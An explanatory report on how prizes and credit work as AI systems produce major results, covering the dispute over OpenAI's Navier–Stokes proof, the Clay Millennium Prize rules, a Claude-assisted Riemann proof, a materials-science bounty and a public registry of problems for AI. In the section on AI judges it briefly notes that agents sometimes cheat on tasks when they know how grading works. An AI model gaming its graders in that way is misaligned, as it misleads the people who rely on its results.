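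Gizmodo's *The Fight Over OpenAI’s Math Breakthrough* reports the rest of Buckmaster's account. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, offered him two ways to share the credit, and both left out Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's main competitor. Buckmaster refused and said he would describe the conversation publicly if OpenAI went ahead. He says Bubeck answered, "Why would you ruin your career?"

Bubeck replied that he could not regard Alpöge as an independent academic once he learned that the pair had used Anthropic's models. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career, calling it an "extremely poor choice of words" that conveyed the opposite of what he meant. OpenAI says in its written account that it offered the pair a joint announcement recognising their priority, because it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes. It denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work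 before its release, but concedes that its models may have benefited from "de-identified data" generated when the two men used its products.

The accounts also differ on timing. Gizmodo places the call with Bubeck on a Friday, which would be 4 September, a day before the agents finished. OpenAI says it first contacted the pair after the Lean check was complete, on 6 September.

The proofs alone don't show whether there was a leak. According to Bubeck, OpenAI's agents solved the Euler problem by entirely different means from the pair's, and without an outside force. Their Navier–Stokes proof does use a method similar to the pair's, but Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been developing that method for years and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a leak. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* adds that a Lean check can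 confirm the mathematics but cannot establish where the ideas came from. OpenAI's training records might establish that.

By OpenAI's own account, though, news that somebody was making progress did reach the company from the pair, and it was enough to start a search costing millions of dollars. Terence Tao warned that researchers may now stop sharing promising directions, since even a rumour can draw a huge AI effort to an unfinished project. Buckmaster and Alpöge seem to have reached a similar conclusion. According to Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI*, they released their November proof before they had finished editing it because they feared others would beat them. The worry extends beyond mathematics. A biology group in Copenhagen has said that a discovery Anthropic announced matched unpublished work the group had shared with Claude.

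### What the Clay rules require

The institute's board adopted the current rules in September 2018. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* lays down this sequence:

1. Publication. A refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, or an outlet that meets similar conditions, must publish a complete solution. The institute can relax the conditions if experts it has chosen advise that a published solution is likely to be correct.
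2. Waiting. At least two years must pass after publication while mathematicians examine the solution.
3. General acceptance. The institute decides whether mathematicians around the world accept the solution. It may consider independent papers and conferences about it, and any awards it has won.
4. Committee. If the institute thinks the case deserves detailed consideration, it appoints at least three people to examine it, including at least two experts in the area.
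5. Award. The institute can give the prize to one person, divide it among several or give it to nobody. It pays special attention to whether the solution depends crucially on insights that others published earlier. It may name those people in the citation or give them a share.

The institute can keep its deliberations secret for fifty years and owes nobody an explanation.

For Navier–Stokes and for P versus NP (whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve), a proof and a disproof go through the same procedure, so a disproof can win the full prize. For the other problems, if someone finds a counterexample but the problem survives in a modified form, the institute may pay a small sum from other funds. That provision doesn't cover Navier–Stokes, so unless the institute changes its rules, which it may do, it cannot treat OpenAI's result as a partial success that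 earns a small award and leads to a better question.

OpenAI put the proof on its own website, which does not start the two-year wait. Even if a journal had accepted it on the day of the announcement, the institute could not have paid before September 2028. OpenAI has said that it does not intend to claim the prize, but the rules have no procedure for claiming it. The institute refuses direct submissions and watches the literature itself, so it could still offer the money, as it did to Perelman. The rules contain nothing about AI. Their references to a "person", "solvers" and "their heirs" suggest human beings but don't clearly exclude a company.

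The provision on earlier insights could matter more than OpenAI's decision. Perelman objected to the award partly because the institute had not included Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered essential to his own. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are in a position comparable to Hamilton's. Buckmaster insists that the key ideas are theirs and wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Infobae noted that OpenAI's announcement does not mention either of them. If the institute accepts OpenAI's proof, it could give them a share of the prize whether or not OpenAI takes one.

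Buckmaster and Alpöge have a weaker claim to a share for that proof, because they released their Euler result only the night before and OpenAI denies having used it. Their November proof is a separate candidate. If the institute cannot decide who deserves the credit, it may award nothing, and it can reopen the question only two years after new information appears.

### The Riemann hypothesis under the same rules

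On the same day in November, Alpöge also published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their field. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from the usual estimate, and this difference is as small as possible if Riemann's conjecture is true.

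Alpöge worked with an unreleased version of Claude for about six weeks. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, they produced a Lean proof of some 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Within a day, Lean specialists had confirmed that the files compiled, that the theorem matched Riemann's statement and that the proof relied on no unproven assumptions. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that they expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

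Alpöge had a much more visible role here than any one person had in OpenAI's proof. He chose the general approach and steered Claude towards it. Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote in the announcement, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. He does not yet understand every argument in the proof.

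By December 2026, no journal had published a complete account of the proof that people can read, so the two-year wait required by the rules had not begun. The institute could easily find experts to advise that the proof is correct, and it could relax its conditions for the publication, but somebody would still have to publish something. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC that the rules were drawn up "in a pre-AI era". It also quotes him on whether Alpöge will get the prize: "We haven't decided."

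The Clay Mathematics Institute gave a firmer indication on 4 December, two days after that interview. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expects that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. It concedes that formal checking was far less developed when it wrote the rules, but considers their principles still valid. Those principles concern both correctness and the acceptance "that flows from understanding".

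This goes further than the rules, which require general acceptance but don't mention understanding. Mathematicians could accept a theorem because Lean has checked it, without being able to explain why it is true. The institute has sole authority to interpret its rules, so it could require understanding too. If it does, who receives the $1 million will depend on Heidari and Mohseni's distinction between verified and understood findings.

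It would also expose a gap in the rules. Whoever turns 17 million lines of Lean into an argument people can follow will supply something the institute regards as necessary. Yet the rules allow credit to be shared only with people whose insights came before the solution, so the explainers would have to count as "solvers", which stretches the meaning of the word.

Around the time of Alpöge's announcement, two researchers released a possible rival, a conventional 940-page proof that took them 12 years, according to Geekweek's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?*. If it holds up, a journal might publish it before anyone has fully explained Alpöge's. Under the prize rules, the waiting period starts at publication, so announcing first gives no advantage.

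### Patents and Nobel Prizes

Patent law is stricter about who can be credited. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied for US patents on a drinks container and a flashing beacon, naming his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court ruled that only a human being can be an inventor under the Patent Act. It left open whether inventions people make with AI's help can be patented. The US Patent and Trademark Office addressed that question in November 2025 guidance, which treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. A person must still have *conceived* the invention, meaning they formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention in their mind.

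Nobody can patent a theorem, but if the patent test applied to the Riemann proof, Alpöge could have trouble passing it. He conceived the strategy but, by his own account, not all of the proof. He would also have a strong reason to exaggerate his part, because without a human inventor there would be no patent. He has less reason to do so under the Clay rules, because the prize doesn't depend on what happened in the solver's mind.

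Nobel Prizes go to people too, and at most three can share one. Only the Peace Prize has gone to organisations. Half of the 2024 chemistry prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold. In effect, the committee rewarded the people who built the AI system for what it could do, and they had designed it for one well-defined problem. A general-purpose model is a harder case because the people who train it may never have heard of the question that a user later answers with it.

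### Two proposals for crediting machine work

Journals have to decide whom to credit before any prize committee does, since every paper needs an author. In *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a position paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Caparelli Piochi argues that AI should never be listed as an author. An AI system cannot sign a copyright agreement, testify in a misconduct investigation, face sanctions or respond to critics. But a ban alone would give researchers an incentive to hide what the AI did and take all the credit. Caparelli Piochi therefore proposes four levels of AI contribution, each with its own form of credit.

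| Level | What the AI does | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Runs computations that people specify | Citation or mention in the methods section |
| Assistant | Suggests options, and people decide | Acknowledgement with details of the model |
| Collaborator | Generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and people validate them | Structured statement of the AI's contribution |
| Autonomous discoverer | Does the research from start to finish and originates the core findings | Mandatory AI contributor section, plus a statement of human accountability |

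The two Millennium proofs are hard to classify. OpenAI's agents look like autonomous discoverers if only the mathematics counts, and more like collaborators if choosing the problem and redirecting the agents count too. Claude seems to have moved from one level to the other within six weeks. The distinction matters less than it might, because Caparelli Piochi wants a contribution statement and named, accountable people at both levels. Naming accountable people would change current practice. The Navier–Stokes paper lists "OpenAI" as its author, but under this scheme individuals would have to answer for specific parts of it.

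When nobody can explain the AI's reasoning, Caparelli Piochi would hold the authors responsible for how they validated the result. The Riemann proof does well by that standard, since anyone with enough computing power can repeat the Lean check. Alpöge could therefore be the accountable author of a proof he doesn't fully understand, even while the Clay Mathematics Institute withholds the prize until people understand it. These positions are consistent, because delaying the prize doesn't stop other mathematicians from using a correct theorem immediately.

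The proposal is less convincing on discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. It compares the AI to a telescope or detector, for which the prize goes to the scientists who built the instrument. For general-purpose models, that comparison would favour the AI companies whenever one of their users discovered something. It would be odd to credit OpenAI with Buckmaster's Euler result because it built Codex, which he used.

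Lu, Karanjai and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Publication*, doubt that any scheme can rely on researchers to report their use of AI. They cite an analysis of over 75,000 papers in which about 0.1% disclosed it, although 70% of journals had made disclosure mandatory. They would have reviewers make two separate judgements. One is about quality, and applies the same standard to people and machines. The other grades the human contribution by comparing the paper with what the best available AI system could have produced when the authors submitted it:

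- Category A: the system could have produced the work.
- Category B: the work needed human direction at identifiable stages.
- Category C: formulating the work was beyond the system.

Journals would keep these grades realistic by running the leading systems on agreed problems and publishing the best results in slots reserved for automated research. Reviewers could then see what a machine can do without having to trust the authors.

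This could work for a routine review of diet studies, which an AI system can finish in hours. It is much harder for frontier research. In August 2026 no reviewer could have known what OpenAI's unreleased model would do in September, and repeating the Navier–Stokes run as a benchmark would cost millions. The grades would also depend heavily on timing. Buckmaster and Alpöge needed most of a year for their Euler result, and then OpenAI's agents solved a related version in 50 hours. The same paper might have earned a B in August and an A in October. Lu and colleagues reduce this problem by fixing the grade at submission and judging it by what the authors knew then. That protects people who have already submitted, but it gives everyone else another reason to rush. The proposal has so far had only a dry run on two example submissions.

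### What a million dollars still buys

As with Erdős's prizes, the money was never the main attraction. Arthur Jaffe, who founded the institute with the businessman Landon Clay, told Harvard Magazine that a solver's name would still be in mathematics books in 500 years, and that most mathematicians cared more about this. AI companies now spend tens of millions of dollars on computing for problems like these, Geekweek reports, and they get publicity in return. The Riemann proof appeared one day after Anthropic's stock market flotation, though there is no evidence that the company planned this.

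The institute's list influenced what OpenAI worked on. The company chose "all open Millennium Prize problems" to test its new model, so thousands of agents worked in 2026 on problems that mathematicians had selected in 2000. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem* quotes Tao calling the problems "lighthouses" that attract human effort. The list probably didn't need prizes of $1 million per problem to have this influence. Jaffe modeled it on the 23 problems that David Hilbert presented a century earlier, which carried no prizes but, in Jaffe's view, determined the course of twentieth-century mathematics.

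The institute gives three purposes for the prizes: to show the public that mathematics has important unsolved problems, to emphasise the value of working on the deepest ones, and to recognise historic achievements. AI solutions serve the first purpose very well but make the second harder to achieve, because a person who might once have spent seven years on such a problem, as Perelman did, now has to consider that a company could solve it in a week. A bigger prize would not make the attempt much more attractive.

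Money could still help people whose work the companies don't pay for. Buckmaster and Alpöge spent their year on fluid equations without an institutional budget, according to Infobae. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa developed forcing long before any agent used it, and the current rules allow the institute to give them a share. The institute would probably need a new rule to pay the people who work out what the 17 million lines mean.

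## A $1 million bounty for five materials science problems

In early November 2026 Discovered Materials, a San Francisco start-up, offered $1 million in total for solutions to five materials science problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute could make a similar offer for proofs because mathematicians largely agree on what a proof is, but in materials science people first had to work out what an answer would look like.

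The largest prize, $400,000, is for explaining superconductivity in materials called cuprates, according to Hindustan Times. Two other problems carry $200,000 each, and the remaining two carry $100,000 each. Eligible individuals, teams and organisations can enter, and there is no fixed deadline. The French technology site Clubic's *Une start-up promet un million de dollars pour résoudre cinq problèmes scientifiques* describes the contest as one for AI models. But Advaith Sridhar, who founded the company with Akash Ramdas, says the contest is meant to measure scientific progress, whoever solves the problems.

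### Two missing theories and three missing methods

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the effect in 1911 in mercury at 4.2 kelvins, about four degrees above absolute zero. Scientific American's *New Clues in the Hunt for a Room-Temperature Superconductor* notes that new superconductors have tended to come before the theories that explain them. Onnes's discovery went unexplained until 1957, when John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published BCS theory. In this theory, vibrations of the crystal draw electrons into pairs, which move without losing energy.

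In 1986 two IBM researchers, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, found superconductivity in a copper oxide, or cuprate (Quanta Magazine, 2022). Some cuprates superconduct at temperatures that cheap liquid nitrogen can reach, and most physicists doubt that vibrations alone can explain this. Electrons in these materials act collectively, which makes them very hard to model, according to Technology Networks' *AI Tool Could Accelerate Discovery of Advanced Superconductors*. The $400,000 is for a theory of how cuprates superconduct.

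Another problem is to develop a theory of why light changes the behavior of materials, especially superconductors. Short laser pulses have produced signs of superconductivity in some materials at temperatures where they normally show none, though physicists dispute what the signals mean. *The path to room temperature superconductivity* lists light among several "knobs" for controlling superconductors, along with pressure, and says researchers have little ability to predict how a given knob will affect a given material.

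The remaining three problems are to find methods of calculation. One concerns the boundary between silicon and silicon dioxide, a combination found in nearly all chips. Silicon atoms form a regular crystal, while the oxide is disordered like glass, so the atoms don't line up and some bonds stay incomplete. These bonds can trap electric charge and change how a transistor switches.

Another method should link a material's grain structure to how well it conducts heat. Many solids consist of small crystals, called grains, and the boundaries between them slow the flow of heat. Chip designers care about this because current AI chips give off about 140 watts of heat per square centimetre, which the company compares to the heat at the nose cone of a re-entering space shuttle.

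The last problem is to improve density functional theory (DFT), the standard way to calculate how electrons behave in molecules and solids. A full quantum description of 100 electrons depends on 300 coordinates, three for each electron, which is far too many to handle directly. DFT works with the density of electrons at each point in space, *n*, which depends on only three. It writes the energy as

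E[n] = T[n] + V[n] + U[n] + E_xc[n].

*T* is the kinetic energy the electrons would have if they didn't interact, *V* is their attraction to the atomic nuclei, and *U* is their average repulsion from one another. The last term, the exchange–correlation energy, covers everything else. Nobody knows a usable exact formula for it, so researchers use approximations, which can be badly wrong. *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon* gives the example of germanium, a well-known semiconductor that is listed as a conductor in a widely used database of DFT results.

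### Why academics had to write the questions

Materials science has no equivalent of Hilbert's list or Erdős's papers, which mathematicians could draw on for problems, as Clubic points out. Its problems also rarely have a yes-or-no answer. "Across materials science, there are phenomena we observe but cannot explain," said Felipe Jornada, a Stanford professor who helped develop the challenges, according to Business Today. Before anyone can offer a prize for explaining a phenomenon, somebody has to decide which observations the explanation must cover, how accurate it must be and where existing partial explanations fall short. These decisions take people who know why earlier attempts failed, so the company asked academics to set the validation criteria as well as the problems.

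Small differences in how a problem is worded can decide who wins. Clubic describes the silicon problem as predicting the structure of the boundary, while Hindustan Times describes it as predicting electrical properties. A method could place every atom correctly and still get the trapped charge wrong. The official rules have to settle such points because the company will pay only for solutions that meet its stated scientific criteria. The press coverage includes neither those criteria nor the judges' names, and entrants would need both.

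A fair test of the three calculation methods is fairly easy to imagine. Organisers could measure heat flow in 20 samples, keep the results secret and ask entrants to predict them to within 10%. CAPeX's *AIS25 Challenge*, a Danish contest for AI methods that predict the properties of catalyst particles, works partly this way. The organisers released data on 1,000 gold nanoparticles and surfaces for training, and first-stage entrants had to submit a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change to a file.

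Organisers should also try their tests on answers they know are right. The organisers of a small malaria contest in 2026 did this before opening it and found that conventional toxicity limits would have rejected coffee and all three approved malaria drugs they tried.

A theory is much harder to test than a method. Cuprates behave oddly even when they are too warm to superconduct, and much current research is about that behaviour. Physicists often experiment on one member of this large family because it splits easily into clean surfaces, so a theory that fits it may not fit the others. Dozens of models already explain part of the evidence. Lean can't determine whether a new model should earn the $400,000 if it predicts the right superconducting temperatures for most cuprates but can't explain their behaviour when warm, and experts might well disagree.

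The history of BCS theory shows how a reasonable criterion could fail. The theory predicts a fixed ratio between the energy needed to break up a pair of electrons at absolute zero, 2Δ, and the temperature at which superconductivity sets in, *T*_c:

2Δ ≈ 3.5 k_B T_c,

where *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Tin fits this well. In lead the ratio is above 4, because its electrons interact with the vibrations more strongly than the simple theory assumes, and physicists needed an extended version to account for it. A jury that had made lead a pass-or-fail test in 1957 would have turned down a theory that later won a Nobel Prize. A loose criterion has the opposite problem, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any data that already exist. Requiring predictions of measurements nobody has made yet would help with this, but then someone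 has to make the measurements.

Even a much simpler claim needs other laboratories to check it. In 2023, South Korean researchers announced a room-temperature superconductor, but others who tried to make the material failed to reproduce the result, according to Chemical Processing's *AI Accelerates Search For Higher-Temperature Superconductors*. That claim concerned one material, while a theory of cuprates would need checks on many, perhaps over several years. A waiting period like the Clay institute's two years would suit such a theory better than a quick verdict.

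### What the agents achieved in several days

Before the launch, Discovered Materials ran advanced AI models on the problems as autonomous agents, with access to the internet and other research resources. After several days on each problem, the models had made little progress.

This is weak evidence about what AI can do in the field. The press reports don't break the results down by problem or give the amount spent. Several days is also a modest effort by 2026 standards. OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working at once on Navier–Stokes, and Discovered Materials thinks OpenAI or Anthropic might do better with newer models or more computing power. "Little progress" is also hard to measure. Agents working on a Lean proof can at least show which steps they have completed, but there is no such record for a partial theory of cuprates. Sridhar has also asked how anyone would know that AI is making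 progress.

More computing power would not remove the need for experiments. In the company's search for chip materials, a model takes about eight hours to find candidates worth submitting, but making one in a laboratory takes about two weeks. In one of the company's benchmarks, experts judged only one of the proposed materials worth making. The founders have said that repeating an experiment often gives a different result because of small, unrecorded changes.

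### What the sponsor stands to gain

Discovered Materials is a business that expects to make money by licensing the materials it discovers or by selling its tools to chip and chemical companies. Mint's *Meet Akash Ramdas and Advaith Sridhar* describes it as a builder of AI "scientists" that look for new semiconductor materials, with $9 million in seed funding. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that backed it, lists it under its earlier name, Matforge, and credits Ramdas with materials that Intel and TSMC have included in their plans.

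Better methods for silicon boundaries, heat flow and DFT would be directly useful to such a business. A theory of cuprates would be less useful, at least soon, but it carries the largest prize, so the list doesn't only reflect the company's commercial needs. The company also gets publicity and a public set of hard tests for its own agents, and it pays nothing if nobody succeeds.

Ownership of the winning solution may matter more to some entrants than the prize. In another company's $1 million chemistry challenge, HeroX's *Official Challenge Rules, Terms & Conditions* required a winner who accepted the money to give the sponsor exclusive, permanent rights to the chemical pathways found with the winning solution. The winner also could not publish the solution's code for five years. On terms like these, someone with a heat-flow method worth several million dollars to chipmakers would do better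 to sell it elsewhere, and the contest would mostly attract people with less valuable methods or other reasons to enter.

The money may also be gone by the time someone earns a prize. The prizes total a ninth of the start-up's seed funding, and a cuprate theory could take longer to develop and win acceptance than many start-ups survive. Putting the $1 million in escrow, with a third party that pays out when the judges decide, would protect entrants.

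### When a bounty beats a grant or a patent

Economists have no agreed theory of when to use prizes, but they have some rules of thumb. A bounty suits a sponsor who knows the goal but not how to reach it, or who can't tell which people might reach it. It also suits work that the market pays too little for. The cuprate problem meets this last condition, since nobody can patent a law of nature and charge others for using it. A better simulation method is a more doubtful case, because its inventor could keep it secret or sell it as software.

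A grant funder picks the researchers and pays them whether or not they succeed. The physicist Inna Vishik received $1.25 million over five years from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation to study cuprates, according to UC Davis' *Physicist Receives $1.25 Million Grant to Investigate Superconductivity*. At that rate, the $400,000 prize would fund about 19 months of her project. A Tulane University team that uses AI to look for new superconductors has a federal grant of $750,000 for nine months and could get up to $15 million more if it does well, Chemical Processing reports. Researchers pursuing a bounty are paid only if they win, so they have to fund the work themselves or find other funding.

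This affects how large a prize has to be. For someone who cares only about the money, entering pays if

p × V > c,

where *p* is the chance of winning, *V* the prize and *c* the cost of trying. Suppose a laboratory could make a serious attempt for $200,000 and had a 10% chance of success. It would need a prize of more than $2 million, so $400,000 would not persuade it. Someone who can set an agent to work for $300 needs only a tiny chance. The same prize is therefore far too small for the laboratory and very generous to the person with the agent.

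Raising the prize to $2 million would attract the laboratory, but also many more $300 attempts. Whoever explained cuprates would already be a strong candidate for a Nobel Prize, and physicists have worked on the problem for 40 years without a bounty. That is an argument for spending extra money on checking rather than on a bigger prize.

Sponsors also choose between a deadline and a fixed goal. A deadline lets judges pick the best entry even if the goal was somewhat vague, though that entry may be poor. A contest with a fixed goal can stay open until someone succeeds, but everyone has to be able to tell when that has happened. Discovered Materials chose a fixed goal and no deadline. Goals are hard to define in materials science, so much depends on how well the academics wrote the criteria.

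### What 400 entries would cost

The numbers from here on are illustrative and do not come from the company. Suppose an attempt at the $400,000 prize costs $300 in computing. Entering is then profitable on average if the chance of success is above 300 ÷ 400,000, or 0.075%. If 400 people enter and checking each entry takes $2,000 of an expert's time, the checking costs $800,000, twice the prize, and every entry may turn out to be wrong.

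A deposit would change the entrants' calculation. If each entrant puts down $2,000 and loses it if the entry fails, entry pays only if

p × 400,000 > 300 + (1 − p) × 2,000.

This gives a chance of about 0.57%, nearly eight times higher than before. Failed entrants' deposits would also cover the cost of checking their entries.

The deposit matters even more once the agent has finished, because the entrant has already spent the $300. If submitting were free, even an entrant who thought the result was almost certainly wrong would have a reason to send it in. The deposit makes submitting worthwhile only if the result has more than a 0.50% chance of being right.

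| Decision | Lowest chance of winning that pays, no deposit | With a $2,000 deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Start a $300 attempt | 0.075% | 0.57% |
| Submit a finished attempt | Anything above zero | 0.50% |

This assumes that entrants can estimate their chances, but many can't. Someone whose agent has written a confidently worded 60-page theory of cuprates may put the odds of winning at 50%. A deposit deters people who know they are unlikely to win but has little effect on those who are sincerely mistaken, except to make them pay for the check.

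More entries also bring diminishing returns. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of being right, 400 entries give a 33% chance of at least one correct solution. Doubling the number to 800 doubles the checking but raises the chance only to 55%. The attempts also may not be independent if many people use the same model. Scientific American describes two papers that answered the same open question in theoretical computer science, both crediting GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. Two of the researchers had heard the question posed at an institute in Berkeley earlier that month, and the two efforts used the model in different ways. A second solution can help check the first, but a sponsor gains little from many copies of the same wrong idea.

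### Staged checks and the trouble with deposits

Few of the 400 entries would need an expert's full attention. A sponsor could run cheap tests first and keep the expensive ones for what survives, for example like this:

| Stage | Entries | Cost per entry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests against known measurements | 400 | $20 | $8,000 |
| Reading by one expert | 60 | $2,000 | $120,000 |
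| Replication by an independent laboratory | 5 | $30,000 | $150,000 |

The total, including laboratory work, is $278,000, about a third of the cost of having an expert read everything. But each stage can reject a correct solution. If the automatic tests and the expert each reject one correct solution in ten, a correct solution has only an 81% chance of reaching the laboratory. An appeal, with the deposit at stake again, would recover some of the correct solutions that were rejected.

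The US Department of Energy ran a staged prize for materials that conduct electricity better than existing ones. In the first stage of the $4.8 million contest, ten teams each won $25,000 for their concepts, plus a stipend for third-party testing, according to HeroX. The first stage also helped the department decide how much improvement to require later. In the second stage, teams had to send samples to approved laboratories, according to University of Houston (2023), which was describing its own team's win. The department thus paid promising entrants to have their work tested instead of charging them a deposit. This costs more, and it works only if judges can tell from a written concept which entrants are promising.

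The main objection to deposits is that they exclude people who can't spare the money. A sum of $2,000 is trivial for an AI company, but it is more than a month's income for many doctoral students. Even students with good ideas would have to risk it on strangers' judgement. A deposit could turn away the outsiders a bounty is meant to attract, such as the clockmaker Harrison.

The sponsor could soften this by keeping the automatic tests free and asking for the deposit only before the expert reading. Entrants would then know that their work had passed the tests before they had to find the money. If one of the 60 remaining entries was correct, each would have on average a 1.7% chance of being correct, well above the 0.50% needed. The sponsor could also waive the deposit for anyone an established researcher vouches for, though this favours people with contacts. Giving everyone one free entry a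 year would be fairer, but the sponsor would have to check identities, since one person can run many agents under many names.

A sponsor that keeps the deposits also has a reason to reject entries. The money should go to the reviewers, and people with no stake in the result should make the decision. Replicators should get the same fee whether they confirm or refute a claim, so that the fee gives them no reason to favour one result.

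Finding reviewers may become easier. In August, RigorLoop (2026) announced a marketplace where a person or an AI agent can hire a vetted expert to check a proof, simulation or scientific claim. The expert receives the whole fee and the customer pays 10% on top, so a $2,000 review would cost $2,200 before payment charges. The customer picks the expert and can contest the finished review. That may be fine for researchers who want to find their own mistakes, but an entrant for a $400,000 prize should not choose the reviewer.

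### Letting three AI models decide

Science Markets, from November 2026, uses three AI models instead of expert judges, and their agreement determines the payout. A verdict from three models should take minutes and cost far less than $2,000 of an expert's time.

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, have already had trouble with human judges. *What to do when prediction markets fail*, from the blog of the investment firm a16z crypto, describes a market with more than $200 million in bets on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. It first settled as "yes", then flipped to "no" after holders of a cryptocurrency token disputed the result. In another case, someone allegedly edited the online map used to settle a bet on territory. The article argues that AI judges combined with blockchain records could be more neutral and harder to manipulate. However, an AI judge that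 relied on an altered map would also have got the answer wrong.

A second and third model add less protection if they make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each model wrongly accepts 10% of bad solutions. If their errors were independent, all three would accept only one bad solution in 1,000. If they shared half of their errors, all three would accept at least 5%, or 20 of every 400 bad entries. Models trained on mostly the same papers probably share many errors. Entrants could also revise a solution until copies of the judging models accept it, and agents sometimes cheat on tasks when they know how the grading works.

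Three models could reasonably decide whether a method predicted 20 secret measurements to within 10%, although an ordinary program could do that too. They could also sort entries before an expert reads them. But in the cuprate contest they would have to choose between theories that physicists still dispute, relying largely on what those same physicists have written.

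## Public lists and government programmes that choose problems for AI

Discovered Materials asked academics to write five problems. The Scientific Challenge Atlas, a public registry, opened in 2026 with four problems, but its organisers want thousands, each written so that an AI agent could start on it immediately. The University of Michigan, OpenAI and two US national laboratories, Argonne and Los Alamos, are developing it. The US government is spending much more on its Genesis Mission, which pays teams to use AI on more than 20 national challenges. Whoever writes such a list chooses the research area, and often the question, before any agent starts work.

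### Problems that need no new experiments

The Scientific Challenge Atlas accepts only open problems for which the decisive evidence already exists. Progress on these depends on somebody deciding to attack the problem and spending enough on computing. The Atlas excludes problems that are "waiting on the world", which nobody can answer until someone runs an experiment or builds a telescope.

The answers to some of these problems follow from published data and theory that nobody has had time to put together. For others, scientists have a reliable model of the system but far too many combinations to try, so an AI would choose which ones are worth computing and a supercomputer would run the physics calculations.

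It can be hard to tell whether a problem belongs in the Atlas. Physicists have measured cuprates for 40 years. If only one theory can fit all those measurements, the existing evidence is enough and the problem qualifies. If two rival theories fit equally well, somebody has to take new measurements to decide between them. Nobody can tell which of these situations we are in until the theories exist.

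Anyone may propose a problem to the Scientific Challenge Atlas by e-mail. Its *Problem Submission Template* (2026) requires a precise question, the form of the answer (such as a number, a formula or a yes or no), the significance of each possible outcome and a way for an independent group to verify the answer. Submitters must also explain why the problem needs no new data and estimate the computing required. Problems without a plausible way to verify the answer are out of scope.

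### Seven loops of supergravity

*The Atlas*, from Scientific Challenge Atlas, so far lists four problems, all in theoretical physics. The first concerns a theory of gravity called N = 8 supergravity. Materials science is marked as coming soon, and there is nothing yet in biology.

Physicists calculate how particles interact by adding up corrections, and the number of "loops" measures how far they have taken the sum. When they treat gravity this way, some corrections can come out infinite, which ruins the theory's predictions. N = 8 supergravity has so much symmetry that many of the infinities cancel. A new infinity at *L* loops in *D* dimensions would require a term with

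(D − 2)L + 2

derivatives, which measure how sharply the gravitational field varies. In four dimensions (three of space and one of time) this comes to 2*L* + 2. The known symmetries forbid every such term with fewer than 16 derivatives, so the first infinity could appear at seven loops.

*The Road to Seven-Loop Supergravity* (2017), a post on the physicist's blog 4 gravitons, explains that people care because the theory might reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics without string theory if the infinities kept failing to appear. One bad sign is already known. Physicists can vary the number of dimensions in their calculations, and in 2018 they found that a term with 16 derivatives does produce an infinity at five loops in 4.8 dimensions.

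On the Atlas's form, the problem would look roughly like this. The answer shape and verification path here are illustrative.

- Question. In four dimensions, does the seven-loop correction to the scattering of four gravitons, the particles thought to carry gravity, contain an infinity?
- Answer shape. Yes or no, with the coefficient of the infinite term. A value clearly different from zero means yes. A "no" needs exact arithmetic or a proof, because a number that is zero to 30 decimal places may still not be zero.
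- Significance. An infinity would mean that the theory needs some extra ingredient. If there is none, physicists would have reason to look for a symmetry they have missed, although an infinity could still turn up at eight loops.
- Why AI could solve it. The problem needs no experiment. Known methods would work in principle, but seven loops involve more than 3 million integrals.
- Verification path. A second group runs the code at lower loops, where physicists know the answers, and then recalculates the seven-loop coefficient by a different method.
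- Computing. One to ten billion tokens, plus a large but uncertain amount of supercomputer time.

The figures for integrals and tokens come from Dnews, a Greek news site that draws on an article in *Science*. Dnews also reports that the four problems could take up to about a billion hours of supercomputer time, and that the organisers hope for solutions within 6 to 12 months. Karthik Duraisamy of the University of Michigan, who helped create the Atlas, expects the problems to take between a hundredth and a tenth of the effort OpenAI put into Navier–Stokes.

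This is about right for tokens, since OpenAI's agents used about 130 billion on the Navier–Stokes proof. At GPT-6 Astra's public price, one to ten billion tokens would cost between $50,000 and $500,000. The supercomputer could cost far more. If we assume that an hour on one processor core costs 2 cents, a billion hours would cost $20 million. The organisers call such estimates highly uncertain.

A physicist who used to work on these calculations also wants AI to attempt the seven-loop problem, but using only the computing an academic can get (4 gravitons, *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field*, 2026). Success would mean that AI had found a way around a limit that experts expected to hold. A solution that took a billion hours of brute-force computing could meet the Atlas's terms but would fail this test.

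### How agents proposed the problems

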